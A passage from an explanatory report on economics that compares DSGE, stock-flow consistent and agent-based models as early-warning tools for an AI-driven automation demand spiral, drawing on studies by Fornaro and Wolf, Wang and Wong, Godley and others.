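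2. It can also produce an ordinary adjustment. A model in which automation always ends in collapse is no more informative than one in which it never does.
3. Economists can measure the parameters that decide which outcome occurs.
4. It runs on data that arrive early enough to act on.

Chen's spiral model, for example, produces both mild and severe outcomes but fails the third test, because there is no direct evidence for the strength of its return link.

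### How a DSGE model works

Many central banks use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. "Dynamic" means households and firms plan ahead. "Stochastic" means random shocks, such as a jump in energy prices, hit the economy. "General equilibrium" means output, prices, wages and interest rates must be consistent with one another.

The textbook DSGE model has three main relationships. Households spend more now if they expect to spend more later or if the real interest rate is low. Firms change their prices only gradually, and raise them faster when output is above potential. The central bank raises its interest rate when inflation or output is too high.

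Suppose the central bank keeps the real interest rate one percentage point too high for three years. In a common version of the model, spending in each of those years is 1 percent lower than in the year after. Economists assume that spending is back to normal in the fourth year and work backward, so it is 1 percent below normal in the third year, 2 percent in the second and 3 percent in the first. The model always shows a recovery because this method assumes one.

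### Why the usual version cannot spiral

The usual DSGE model has a single representative household, which earns all the wages and owns all the firms. If automation moves $3 from wages to profits, the same household gets the money either way, so its spending doesn't change. Ferlaino blames this assumption for much of the exaggerated rebound in employment in such models.

The labor share also hardly moves. Many models use a Cobb-Douglas production function, which gives workers and capital fixed shares of income whatever their prices. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives a more general rule. More AI lowers the labor share only if firms can substitute it for people easily enough that a 1 percent fall in its price relative to wages raises its use relative to labor by more than 1 percent. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the rise is exactly 1 percent, so the labor share stays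 the same.

The solution method would exclude a spiral even if the equations contained one. Researchers usually replace the equations with linear approximations around a steady state, and the software keeps only paths that return to it. Some variables, such as prices and spending, can jump when news arrives, so the software picks starting values for them that lead back to the steady state. Others, such as the stock of machines, cannot jump. If the gap between one of these and its steady state grew 10 percent every quarter, no path would lead back, and the software would report that the model had no stable solution. The researcher would normally treat this as a fault and change the parameters, so the results would never show a loop gain of 1.1.

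This method works well for small shocks to an economy that is already close to its long-run steady state. Wang and Wong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, argue that it is "no longer innocuous with AI", because the technology is too new to assume that today's economy is near that state. They instead compute the economy's whole path from the present.

### A false alarm that the usual version does explain

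The standard DSGE model cannot produce a spiral, but it can explain why people work less for a time after technology improves. Suppose a bakery sells 1,000 loaves a day at a price that it reviews once a year. A new oven lets each baker make 5 percent more bread per hour. Until the price falls, customers still buy only 1,000 loaves, so the bakery needs almost 5 percent fewer hours of work.

In *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle* (1999), Galí looked for this effect by splitting changes in productivity and hours worked into a part due to technology and a part due to everything else. After technology improved, hours fell and stayed lower for some time in most G7 countries and under most versions of the method. Economists who measured hours differently got different results. Karl Whelan found that Galí's results held up when he changed the data definitions and the number of past quarters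 in the estimate, but the rival method's results did not.

A drop in hours soon after companies adopt AI is therefore weak evidence of a spiral. Galí found that hours and productivity moved in opposite directions after technology shocks and in the same direction after other shocks, so falling hours with rising productivity would suggest that technology caused the drop, rather than an ordinary recession. But a slump caused by automation would show the same pattern.

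### Fornaro and Wolf's AI slump

Fornaro and Wolf add such a slump to a DSGE model in their April 2026 paper on AI. Nine-tenths of people in the model are workers, who spend everything they earn. The rest are owners, who hold all the capital and value wealth for its own sake, so they save more of each extra dollar as they get richer. Production consists of many tasks, and each always receives the same share of spending. Machines can do a fraction *J* of the tasks, and firms use them for all of these because machines are cheaper than people. Owners therefore receive a share *J* of income and workers receive 1 − *J*. Money wages adjust slowly, so there can be unemployment.

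Slow wage adjustment is as important here as the difference between workers and owners. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), moving income toward households that spend more lowers output, because those households save less, which reduces investment. Spending never falls short in that simulation, so only the amount of capital the economy builds matters. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, spending can fall short, and the same shift in income raises output.

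Their main result follows in five steps:

1. Output, *Y*, equals total spending, which consists of workers' consumption, (1 − *J*)*Y*, plus owners' consumption and investment.
2. Subtracting workers' consumption from both sides leaves *JY* = owners' consumption + investment. Owners' income therefore equals what they consume and invest.
3. The capital stock is worth *JY*/(*r* + *δ*), where *r* is the real interest rate and *δ* is the rate at which capital wears out. If the central bank holds *r* fixed, owners' wealth changes only when *JY* changes.
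4. Owners' consumption depends on their wealth, and in a steady state investment just replaces worn-out capital. Both sides of the equation in step 2 therefore depend on *J* and *Y* only through *JY*.
5. Only one positive value of *JY* satisfies that equation, so *JY* must be the same before and after automation. If *J* rises, *Y* has to fall in proportion.

Fornaro and Wolf let *J* rise from 0.40 to 0.43. Output then falls to 0.40/0.43, or 93 percent, of its old level. It falls by the same amount in the earlier example, where the labor share drops from 60 to 57 percent. In both cases, owners' total income does not rise.

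The table shows where the economy settles, using their parameter values. Output and employment both start at 100.

| | Before automation | Real interest rate held fixed | Full employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' consumption | 60.0 | 53.0 | 62.7 |
| Owners' consumption | 10.7 | 10.7 | 11.3 |
| Investment | 29.3 | 29.3 | 36.0 |
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 |
| Employment | 100 | 87 | 100 |
| Real interest rate | 5.5% | 5.5% | about 4.7% |

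Potential output rises by 10 percent only if firms build the extra capital in the last column. In the slump they don't, because they expect few customers. Even if everyone had a job, the old capital stock would limit the rise in output to less than 1 percent. Fornaro and Wolf warn that looking only at unemployment would therefore underestimate the loss.

Output per worker is about 7 percent higher in the slump, and employment is 13 percent lower. Galí found the same combination after ordinary improvements in technology. In Galí's case people go back to work as prices adjust, but in the slump they stay unemployed for as long as the central bank holds the real rate at 5.5 percent.

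### A lower steady state, not a runaway fall

The fall stops at 7 percent because each round of lost spending is smaller than the last. If output stayed at 100 after automation, workers would spend 57, owners would consume slightly more than before, and the higher return on machines would raise investment to about 31.5. Total spending would be 99.3, which is 0.7 short of output. Each dollar of lost output then cuts spending by about 90 cents, made up of 57 cents of workers' consumption, 31 cents of investment and 2 cents of owners' consumption. With this loop gain of 0.90, the initial shortfall of 0.7 grows roughly tenfold, to about 7.

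That gain is very high because the model has no taxes or imports and investment falls in step with sales. With the multiplier of 1.7 from Chodorow-Reich's review, the same initial shortfall would reduce output by little more than 1 percent. The 7 percent figure is therefore probably too high for a three-point shift in income in an economy like the United States.

The size of the shift is also uncertain. Fornaro and Wolf call their numbers "highly speculative" and present them as an illustration. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which AI raises the capital share by only 0.3 percentage points. With that estimate, their formula would give a 0.7 percent fall in output.

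Even with a gain of 0.90, the model cannot produce a demand spiral, because firms already automate everything they can and a fall in demand cannot lead them to automate more. The model passes the second test but fails the first. It gives the conditions under which a slump can last without a spiral.

### What monetary policy can do about it

The second and third columns of the table have the same technology and the same distribution of income between workers and owners, and differ only in what the central bank does. Fornaro and Wolf hold the real interest rate fixed to show what would happen without a policy response, but they do not predict this outcome.

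If the central bank instead keeps everyone employed, automation causes a boom led by investment, because firms need more machines to use the new technology. Workers' consumption drops at first, since their share of income falls before productivity has risen much, but it eventually passes its old level. The early dip would look like the start of a slump to anyone watching only consumer spending.

Inflation rises at the start of the boom. Machines take over tasks, so firms want fewer workers at the going wage, and real wages must fall to keep everyone employed. If all the automation came at once, before firms had built any new capital, workers' total real pay would have to fall from 60 to about 57.3, a cut of 4.4 percent. If money wages didn't fall, prices would have to rise by about 4.6 percent to cut real wages by the same amount. In Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, the automation arrives over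 several years, so inflation rises by less. Later, new capital makes workers more productive, and inflation drops slightly below target.

A central bank that aimed only to hold inflation steady would have to keep interest rates high during this early phase, and employment would fall. Fornaro and Wolf contrast their result with the view of Kevin Warsh, who argued before becoming Fed chair that AI would push inflation down. If AI raises productivity but inflation stays high, a policymaker who expected inflation to fall might conclude that the economy was overheating and tighten policy just as jobs were disappearing.

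The natural interest rate also rises during the investment boom, then falls below its starting level because workers receive a smaller share of income and spend less. The central bank may then be unable to cut its policy rate far enough. In one version of the model, safe bonds pay 5 percentage points less than other capital, so their real return starts at 0.5 percent. Full employment eventually requires a rate slightly below zero, but Fornaro and Wolf assume that the real rate cannot go that low. Output then settles only about 2 percent above its starting level instead of 10 percent. A small shortfall in interest rate cuts lowers output this much because the loop gain is so high.

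Real central banks have more room to cut rates. When inflation is 2 percent, a policy rate of zero means a real rate of minus 2 percent. In June 2026, the New York Fed (2026) estimated that the natural rate would be 2.0 percent at the end of that year, with a two-in-three chance that it would be between 0.7 and 3.3 percent. At the central estimate, the Federal Reserve could cut the real rate by about four points. The fall of less than one point in Fornaro and Wolf's example would use only a small part of that room, although a larger shift in income or a simultaneous recession might use all of it.

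In another model, automation could require much larger interest rate cuts. *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, a Bank of Canada staff paper by Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026), divides the economy into one sector that adopts AI and one that does not. Wages cannot fall in the short run, so people in the AI sector lose their jobs. When AI makes workers more productive at their existing tasks, a rate cut of 1.48 percentage points restores full employment. When AI takes over their tasks, with the same effect on output, restoring full employment requires a cut of 3.34 points.

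Those cuts cause inflation in the rest of the economy, which had no unemployment before them. The two sectors need different interest rates, but the central bank can set only one. If AI makes workers more productive in a large enough sector, falling prices there can offset rising prices elsewhere, so total inflation looks normal while the labor market is in trouble. With automation, prices rise in both sectors, so inflation does reveal the problem.

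The Canadian model cannot produce a spiral either. It has one household, and next year's spending always returns to its pre-AI level, so each interest rate cut has a predictable effect on spending now. Brault and colleagues do usefully warn that holding up employment with low interest rates may delay changes the economy needs to make.

Signs of something like Fornaro and Wolf's early phase appeared in 2026. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) reported that data center construction was putting upward pressure on interest rates, which weaker housing investment was offsetting for the time being. AI was also raising some prices, with no clear sign yet that it was lowering inflation. However, an investment boom would have these effects even if AI replaced no workers.

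### Employment subsidies

Fornaro and Wolf argue that governments should help central banks by subsidizing wages or cutting taxes on labor. If the government pays 5 percent of every firm's wage bill and taxes owners to cover the cost, firms still spend 57 percent of income on labor. Workers receive 57/0.95, or 60 percent, their old share, and firms keep using the new machines.

The subsidy helps with both of the central bank's problems. It makes labor cheaper for firms, so prices don't have to rise to cut real wages. In the example with sudden automation, labor had to become 4.4 percent cheaper, and a 5 percent subsidy would cover that. The subsidy also moves income to people who spend it, which raises the natural interest rate and makes the central bank less likely to run out of room to cut interest rates.

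A subsidy's effect on investment depends on the state of the economy. At full employment, workers' extra spending forces the central bank to raise interest rates, so firms build fewer machines. In a slump, the extra spending encourages firms to invest. Introducing the subsidy too early would therefore slow the building of the capital that eventually raises wages.

The model leaves out some weaknesses of the proposal. Owners pay a lump-sum tax, a fixed amount regardless of what they earn or do, whereas a real tax on profits might discourage investment. Fornaro and Wolf also assume that the subsidy is too small to change which tasks firms automate. A larger one could persuade some firms to keep people in work that machines do better. That could be worth accepting to avoid a long slump, but not to smooth an ordinary adjustment, so the government would still need to know which case it faced.

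### Wang and Wong's job losses without weak demand

Wang and Wong's model produces much larger job losses, and weak spending plays no part in them. It is a search model, in which people take time to find jobs and firms take time to fill them. AI learns from people at work, and its capability grows at the rate *μH* − *δ*, where *H* is the share of the workforce with jobs, *μ* is how fast AI learns, and *δ* is how fast it deteriorates as errors build up. As AI becomes more capable, firms more often get the chance to replace a worker. The firm and the worker then renegotiate, and the worker keeps the job only if it is worth more to the two of them together than the AI is to the firm.

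The model has three steady states. In one, AI deteriorates faster than it learns and disappears. In another, firms replace workers until too few are left for AI to learn from, and it stops improving. In the third, AI improves forever and employment stays high, because firms use the threat of replacement to hold down wages instead of carrying it out.

Using US data, Wang and Wong find that the economy is heading for the steady state in which AI stops improving. Employment falls from 95 percent of the workforce to 73 percent, a loss of 23 percent, and about half of the loss comes in the first five years. Output per worker rises by 366 percent.

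The long-run job loss depends on only two numbers. AI stops improving when *μH* = *δ*, so employment *H* settles at *δ*/*μ*, which is 0.462/0.632, or 73 percent. Wang and Wong base *δ* on Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles about every 18 months. They base *μ* on the learning rate, a machine learning setting that they put at 0.001 per hour of use and say typically ranges from 0.0001 to 0.01. At the low end, AI would deteriorate faster than it learned, and employment would not fall. At the high end, if the economy headed for the same kind of steady state, only about 7 percent of the workforce would have jobs. It is also doubtful that a setting in training software measures how quickly AI learns an occupation. The model therefore fails the third test badly, and its 23 percent figure is not a useful forecast.

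If firms have much more bargaining power than Wang and Wong assume in their main case, the economy could reach either of the last two steady states from the same starting point. In one, firms expect AI to make workers ever more valuable, so they keep their workers, which lets AI learn faster and makes the expectation come true. In the other, firms expect less and replace their workers. Wang and Wong conclude that current data could not distinguish the two. Even perfect measurements of today's economy may therefore not be enough for an early warning if the outcome depends on what firms expect.

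The model can also generate employment cycles by itself. When employment is high, AI learns quickly from workers, and as it improves it displaces them. AI then deteriorates because it has fewer people to learn from, so employment recovers. Wang and Wong compare this to predators and prey. The cycles appear when firms have all the bargaining power, hiring responds more strongly to the value of a job than in the main calibration, and productivity responds to AI nearly six times as strongly. They do not appear in the main calibration. If such cycles occurred in the real economy, the first downturn could be deep and still reverse without government action.

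Wang and Wong also recommend subsidizing jobs, but for a different reason from Fornaro and Wolf. Each employed person helps to train AI that everyone uses, and employers ignore this benefit when they replace someone. A subsidy meant to offset weak spending might therefore be justified even without a demand problem, so its success would not prove that demand was the cause.

### What central banks can see with these models

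Newer models include more realistic differences between households. In *The Demand Externality of Automation*, Bayraktar lets households differ in skill and wealth and lets firms choose how much to automate. Automation can have good results when many people own shares in firms, but firms can automate too much when ownership is concentrated and displaced workers spend most of what they earn. The model compares steady states, so it cannot show whether a fall in spending is speeding up during the transition between them.

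The New York Fed's DSGE model comes closest to passing the fourth test. Its June 22, 2026 forecast used official data through the first quarter, then professional forecasters' estimates of second-quarter growth and inflation and bond yields through late May. These data are about as current as a model based on national accounts can use, but unemployment claims and job postings are available sooner.

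The forecasts are also very uncertain. The model's central estimate for growth in 2027 was 0.2 percent, with a two-in-three chance of a result between −5.0 and 5.2 percent. A fall in output of almost 5 percent, about as large as in the 2007 to 2009 recession, would be within that range, so it would not by itself suggest that something new was happening.

Such a fall would be even harder to explain. The forecast treats the AI boom as a series of favorable investment shocks that raise growth, and attributes unexpectedly high inflation to shocks to firms' markups, the gap between prices and costs. The researchers think these markup shocks may reflect tariffs and energy prices. In many models of this kind, higher markups are also the main thing that can lower the labor share. If automation moved income from workers to owners, the shift could appear in the model as higher markups, and economists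 might blame tariffs or weak competition.

Lenzu, in a New York Fed staff report, points out that AI may also change potential output and the natural interest rate. Economists need both to judge whether spending is too low, but cannot observe either directly. If AI had raised potential output by 5 percent while the central bank's estimate had risen by only 1 percent, the bank would mistake a 4 percent shortfall in spending for full employment.

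## What stock-flow consistent and agent-based models add

A DSGE model measures a shortfall in spending against potential output and the natural interest rate, neither of which anyone can observe. Stock-flow consistent (SFC) models start from payments, which statisticians record. Every payment in them has a payer and a receiver, and every surplus or deficit changes somebody's balance sheet. Agent-based models (ABMs) start from individual households and firms, each following its own rules, and add up what they do. Some models combine the two approaches.

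### Who pays whom

SFC accounting rests on "quadruple entry", a principle that *Stock-flow consistent macroeconomic model with nonuniform distributional constraint* (2017) credits to the American economist Morris Copeland. Each payment is recorded as four entries, so money can't appear from nowhere or vanish. When a firm pays a clerk $1,000, the firm's costs and the clerk's income both rise by $1,000, and the same amount moves from the firm's bank deposit to the clerk's.

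Suppose an economy without foreign trade produces 100. Firms pay 60 in wages and 25 in dividends, and keep 15, which they invest in equipment. Households pay 20 in tax and spend the other 65. The government spends the 20 it collects. Nobody has a surplus or a deficit. Automation then cuts wages to 57, and firms keep the extra 3 in the bank. The table shows the payments if households keep spending 65.

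| Payment | Households | Firms | Government | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | +57 | −57 | | 0 |
| Dividends | +25 | −25 | | 0 |
| Taxes | −20 | | +20 | 0 |
| Consumption | −65 | +65 | | 0 |
| Government purchases | | +20 | −20 | 0 |
| Surplus or deficit | −3 | +3 | 0 | 0 |

Investment is missing from the table because firms buy equipment from one another, so the payments cancel within their column. Every other row adds up to zero, so the last row must too. If firms save 3 more than they invest, the rest of the economy has to spend 3 more than it receives, whatever people intend.

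The economy can satisfy the arithmetic in several ways.

| What happens | Households | Firms | Government | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms invest the extra 3 after all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Households borrow 3 to keep spending | −3 | +3 | 0 | 100 |
| The government borrows 3 and gives it to households | 0 | +3 | −3 | 100 |
| Firms don't invest more and nobody borrows | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93 |

In the last row, households cut their spending to match their income. Output falls to 93, as in the earlier examples of a three-point shift in income. At that level, firms again keep 15 in profits, equal to what they invest.

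Borrowing keeps output at 100, so a ministry that looked only at output, jobs and consumption would see nothing wrong. But household debt grows by 3 a year. After ten years it is 30, or about 38 if households also borrow to pay interest at 5 percent. A debt of 38 is 61 percent of their yearly income after tax. If lenders then cut back on lending or households on borrowing, the fall in output that automation would have caused at the start happens all at once. A falling wage share is therefore a warning sign when household debt or public deficits are holding up consumption, and this combination can appear years before sales weaken.

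The sign disappears if firms pay out the extra 3 as dividends to rich owners who save it and workers borrow 3, because the deficits and surpluses then cancel within the household column. Detecting it in that case requires separate figures for rich and poor households. The same balances can also arise even when machines haven't replaced any workers. In a housing boom, for example, families borrow to spend, and firms' sales and profits rise.

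The example also assumes that firms leave their extra profit idle. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines the opposite case, in which automation becomes "financially self-sustaining" and relies less and less on workers' savings. When firms spend their profits on more machines, they create demand for those machines, so no other sector needs to run a deficit. The labor share could then fall a long way without setting off this warning.

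Economists have used stock-flow consistent (SFC) models to explain the American debt boom. According to *Emergent poverty traps and inequality at multiple levels impedes social mobility* (2024), Zezza's 2008 model shows rising inequality since the 1980s pushing up private spending relative to income through household debt and housing, which put growth on a potentially unstable path. Van Treeck's 2013 model of the United States, Germany and China adds the foreign sector and links inequality and national institutions to both household debt and trade imbalances. Automation is at most one of many possible causes of inequality in these models.

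### Godley's warning in 1999

The best-known test of the method came before the debt boom ended. By 1999 the US economy had been growing for nearly eight years, and official forecasters expected the growth to continue. The British economist Wynne Godley, who helped develop SFC modeling, disagreed in the Levy Economics Institute's *Seven Unsustainable Processes* (1999).

Godley's argument started from the fact that the balances of the private sector, the government and the rest of the world must add up to zero. In the first quarter of 1999, the government had a surplus of 2.2 percent of GDP and the country had a deficit with foreigners of about 3 percent, so the private sector had to be running a deficit of 5.2 percent, the largest on record. Companies paid for almost all their investment out of profits, so households were running the deficit. Net lending to the private sector had grown from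 about 1 percent of its disposable income at the end of 1991 to 15 percent.

For growth to continue as forecast, private debt would have had to rise from about 1.6 times a year's disposable income to nearly 2.5 times by 2008. Godley thought borrowing would stop growing well before then. If spending fell back to its normal relationship with income and the government did not loosen its budget, he expected a severe and unusually long recession.

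Accounting shows that households are in deficit, but concluding that they can't stay there requires an assumption about behavior. Godley assumed that people and institutions keep their debts and assets in a fairly stable proportion to income. He had some evidence for this, since total debt, counting the private sector, the government and the country's net position abroad, had stayed near 1.7 times private disposable income since 1960. Between 1961 and 1992, GDP had also grown about as fast as the combined push from public spending and exports, after allowing for taxes and imports. After 1992, GDP grew by 3.3 percent a year and that push by only 0.6 percent.

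Godley worked out six projections to 2003 and declined to say which was most likely. In the mildest, which followed the official forecast, unemployment was 4.8 percent in 2003. In the worst, share prices fell by 40 percent at the end of 1999, private debt returned to its mid-1990s level and unemployment reached 9.6 percent.

Several parts of this proved accurate. Share prices fell by almost half between 2000 and 2002, a recession followed in 2001, and unemployment averaged 6.0 percent in 2003. The budget surplus vanished, as Godley had said it would if private spending weakened, and by 2003 the federal deficit was more than 3 percent of GDP. But the recession was short, and output grew by an average of nearly 3 percent a year from 1998 to 2003, faster than in any of the six projections. Unemployment rose anyway because productivity was growing quickly.

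Households did not cut back either. They borrowed more, largely against their homes, for several more years. The severe recession began only in December 2007, and unemployment reached 10 percent in October 2009.

Godley had said that his analysis covered the next 5 to 15 years, and the crisis came within that period. He also warned that booms "often continue much longer than anyone can believe possible", which makes his forecast hard to fault. He advised against loosening the budget immediately, since the credit boom was near its peak. But a finance minister who accepted everything in the report would have known only that a large stimulus would be necessary at some point in the next decade, not when.

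The foreign part of Godley's forecast was the least accurate. He expected American debts to foreigners to climb toward 45 percent of GDP by 2008, worried about an exchange crisis, and thought that balanced growth would require the dollar to lose about a fifth of its value. No run on the dollar followed, and in the panic of late 2008 investors bought dollars. The blog post *Godley* (2012) paraphrases a comment by the economist Scott Fullwiler, who thought all the projections had proved accurate except those about the foreign sector. His assessment is friendly, but he seems right about the exception.

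Godley fitted an equation for private spending to data up to mid-1997, then used it to predict the next five quarters with an average error of only about 0.2 percent. This accuracy is easy to overrate because the equation used the actual lending, share prices and house prices of those quarters. Spending was predictable once lending was known, but nobody could say how long the lending would go on. Households that borrow to make up for wages lost to automation would create the same problem, so their borrowing could be a warning sign for years before any downturn.

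### How many small decisions produce a tipping point

Godley's model treats the private sector as a single unit, while an agent-based model gives each household and firm its own wages, debts and rules. In each period, firms decide how many people to employ based on their sales, workers decide what to buy with their pay, and those purchases become the next period's sales. Total sales aren't known in advance, so the modeler finds them by running the model.

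A simple example with made-up numbers shows why the differences between firms matter. Each firm automates once its sales have fallen by a certain percentage, its limit. A fifth of firms have limits spread evenly between 0 and 4 percent, and the rest have limits spread evenly between 4 and 8 percent. For every 1 percent of firms that automate, dismissed workers buy less and every firm's sales fall by another 0.1 percent. The table shows these further falls, in percent, after an outside shock cuts sales by either 1.9 or 2.1 percent.

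| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total with the shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock of 1.9 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Shock of 2.1 | 1.05 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 1.35 | 2.70 | 2.80 | 12.1 |

The two cases look the same for four rounds. Each round is half the size of the one before, so an economist would measure a loop gain of 0.5 in both. After the larger shock, the total fall in sales then passes 4 percent, the point at which the other four-fifths of firms begin to automate. Each further drop in sales now leads far more firms to automate, which raises the gain to 2 and turns the fall into a demand spiral that ends only when every firm has automated. After the smaller shock, 19 percent of firms automate and the rest never do.

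A model with one average firm would miss this. The average limit is 5.2 percent, so the average firm would not automate after either shock, and sales would fall by 1.9 or 2.1 percent and then stop falling. The outcome depends on how many firms are close to their limits, which nobody knows for real firms. The example is also a reason to be cautious about evidence from mild recessions, because the loop gain in a shallow fall may be very different from the gain in a deep one.

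### Agent-based models of automation

*Technological unemployment and income inequality* (Carvalho and Di Guilmi, 2019) combines the two methods to study the effects of labor-saving technology. Its model has many workers with different wages and a single firm sector. Spending determines output, which stays below what firms could produce, so demand can always fall short. Workers can borrow, and the unemployed follow the same consumption rule as the employed. Workers in debt repay before they spend, so households buy less the more they owe.

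In Carvalho and Di Guilmi's simulations, technological unemployment can destabilize the economy. A larger profit share makes this worse by amplifying the harm that income inequality does to growth and the business cycle. Household debt is central to the mechanism. Borrowing supports consumption for a time, but repayments then reduce it, and more people lose their wages as sales fall. They compare the effect to that of defaults, although the model has no separate banks or firms that could fail.

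Carvalho and Di Guilmi set no limit on government borrowing, yet public debt did not explode in any of their scenarios, because the economy collapsed first. They expect that a limit would reduce demand and cause the collapse sooner. In an economy like the one they model, a ministry that watched only its own budget would miss the warning sign, which is household debt.

Carvalho and Di Guilmi relate technical change to Verdoorn's law, the tendency of productivity to grow faster when output does. If productivity follows output, a slump slows labor-saving technology and so protects jobs. The alleged automation spiral requires the opposite effect, so their model does not simulate it. The collapse would instead come from debt and the ordinary multiplier.

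Leonard Wossnig's *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, the simulation in which spending never falls short, also combines an agent-based model with stock-flow consistent accounting. It follows 2,000 households, a single firm, a government and foreign owners for 600 periods. Wossnig sets the pace of automation in advance, and machines' share of tasks rises from 50 to about 95 percent.

He mainly asks which taxes reach the profits from AI when a foreign company owns it. In the main scenario, about 13 percent of output leaves the country as license fees. Corporate tax collects almost none of this, while a 10 percent levy on AI revenue raises 3.7 percent of output. If the government doesn't tax the fees, the foreign owner uses them to buy about 70 percent of the country's capital. That figure assumes the owner reinvests everything in the country. If it took all the money out as goods instead,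 it would own none of the capital, but output would be roughly 30 percent lower.

The model's assumptions matter more here than these results. The firm never holds spare cash and invests whatever the economy saves, so it cannot leave its profits idle. Households cannot overdraw their accounts, so they cannot borrow to replace lost wages. Output always equals potential output. Two of the four outcomes in the earlier table, household borrowing and a fall in output, therefore cannot happen in the model. Wossnig acknowledges this and calls a recession caused by displacement "arguably the outcome the displacement literature fears most".

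In Wossnig's model, public deficits are the only part of the warning sign that can appear. When the government pays everybody a basic income out of a 15 percent income tax, it borrows every year and its debt explodes, but production is unaffected. Wossnig also calculates unemployment, which settles between 10 and 20 percent if new tasks largely keep up with automation and heads toward half the workforce if none appear. But these figures are added after the model has determined output, by treating part of the fall in the labor share as lost jobs instead of lower pay, so unemployment doesn't reduce anybody's sales.

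These two models use the same accounting and both deal with automation, but only one can collapse. The difference comes from the rule that sets output, which depends on spending in Carvalho and Di Guilmi's model and on productive capacity in Wossnig's. Neither paper tests its rule against data, so the disagreement comes from assumptions made before either model was run.

In the Keynes-plus-Schumpeter models of Giovanni Dosi and his colleagues, demand matters, as in Keynes, and innovation arrives in waves, as in Schumpeter. Some firms invent and build machines, and others buy them to make consumer goods. Dosi, Pereira and colleagues extended these models to include the arrival of entirely new technologies and industries, each with its own pattern of job creation, job loss and consumption. They examine when the jobs created and destroyed tend to balance, and emphasize the role of a relatively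 fair and stable distribution of income.

In one respect, this model is closer to an early-warning tool than the models discussed above. It may or may not produce an ordinary adjustment, because new industries can arrive too late or employ too few people. In those models, the forces that create new work are either missing or follow a rate the modeler chose. But Carvalho and Di Guilmi note that technical change in the Keynes-plus-Schumpeter models comes from the supply side. Firms innovate in response to research opportunities, so these models don't show weak sales speeding up automation either.

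### Free rules, free numbers

The freedom that lets a modeler build a tipping point into an ABM also lets them produce almost any other result. If the firms' limits in the example above are instead spread evenly between 0 and 20 percent, the tipping point disappears and the model simply doubles any shock.

Modelers can respond by varying the parameters to see which ones matter, which shows economists what to measure. Wossnig ran the model about 1,150 times, varying eight parameters. Wealth inequality depended mostly on how much investment returns differ between households, and the government's finances depended almost entirely on how easily machines can replace people. The unemployment rate varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on how much displacement turns into joblessness instead of lower wages, but Wossnig describes this parameter as the one with the weakest evidence behind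 it.

Critics also object that people in these models follow fixed rules and never reconsider. A real firm would act differently if it expected a ten-year slump rather than a mild one, and a real household that saw its occupation disappearing would save more. Defenders can answer that real people are less foresighted than DSGE models suppose. In Ganong and Noel's study, the people who did not save for the end of their benefits behaved much more as if they were following a simple rule than a careful plan. DSGE models also build in recovery through their solution method, which is harder for a reader to find and change than a written rule. These arguments support using rules, but they don't show that any particular rule is right.

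The most important rule in a model of a demand spiral is when firms with falling sales automate, but modelers have better data on where displaced workers go. In *Beyond Efficiency*, del Rio-Chanona, Frank and colleagues recommend combining detailed occupational data with networks and agent-based models, particularly for periods when jobs disappear quickly and the labor market is far from settled. Such a model could improve estimates of how long people stay out of work, and therefore how long their spending stays low.

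Passing accounting checks is also weak evidence that a model describes the economy correctly. Wossnig's model passes 142 automated tests and its books balance in every period, but they would balance even if its account of the economy were completely wrong. Reproducing broad features of real economies, such as irregular recessions or a few very rich households, is not enough either, because many different models can do that. Carvalho and Di Guilmi left a closer match to real data for later work, and Wossnig has not yet compared his main results with observed income shares or foreign investment.

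### Forecasting against standard models

Forecasting is a harder test, because the data can prove the model wrong. In *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model* (2023), Poledna and colleagues used national accounts, census data and business records to build a model of Austria with millions of individual households and firms. They tested its forecasts on data they had not used to build it, and found that it could compete with a DSGE model and a standard statistical model, which earlier ABMs had not managed.

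This forecasting success is the best answer to the charge that ABMs can't be tested, but it doesn't show that they could detect a demand spiral. Austria had no wave of AI layoffs in the years they forecast, so the result is weak evidence of how firms would behave in one. Matching a DSGE model is also a modest standard here, given how wide the New York Fed's range for 2027 was.

Still, a model built this way can track households separately, which a DSGE model with one household cannot. In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024), each household has its own income, benefits, rent, consumer loans and mortgage, and the model records which bank it owes. If workers were borrowing from savers, the debts would appear even though they cancelled out in the household total. A modeler could then add the return link at several strengths and see how strong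 it would have to be before borrowing stopped holding up sales.

The methods also differ in how current their data are. The Federal Reserve publishes the borrowing and lending of each US sector about ten weeks after a quarter ends, and an economist can calculate the balances in an afternoon. A detailed ABM needs census and industry data that are often years old. Old data may be acceptable for the number of firms in each industry, which changes slowly, but not for firms' willingness to automate, which may be changing fast.

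The table scores the three classes of model, as economists have built them so far, on the four tests.

| Test | DSGE models | SFC models | Agent-based models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can produce a demand spiral | Fail. The usual version always recovers, and versions with workers and owners settle at a lower steady state. | Partly. They can produce long slumps, but a spiral driven by automation requires a return link that nobody has measured. | Partly. Tipping points arise easily, but the main automation models have no return link. |
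| Can produce an ordinary adjustment | Pass. | Pass, if firms invest their profits or other spending fills the gap. | Pass. New industries can also fail to arrive in time. |
| Economists can measure the decisive parameters | Partly. Spending habits are measurable, but potential output is not. | Partly. Sector balances are well measured, but the debt level at which people stop borrowing is not. | Fail so far. Results depend on rules and rates with little evidence behind them. |
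| Runs on timely data | Partly. Quarterly forecasts exist, with very wide ranges. | Pass for detecting the imbalance, fail for dating the turn. | Partly. Forecasting versions exist, but much of their detail is old. |

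## What the labor share reveals

In nearly every model where automation leaves an economy short of spending, the labor share falls first. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which calculates the main US figure, reported a record low for each of the first three quarters of 2026. Before treating those records as the start of a demand spiral, a finance ministry needs to know what the figure measures and why it was falling long before companies could use AI.

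### What counts as labor income

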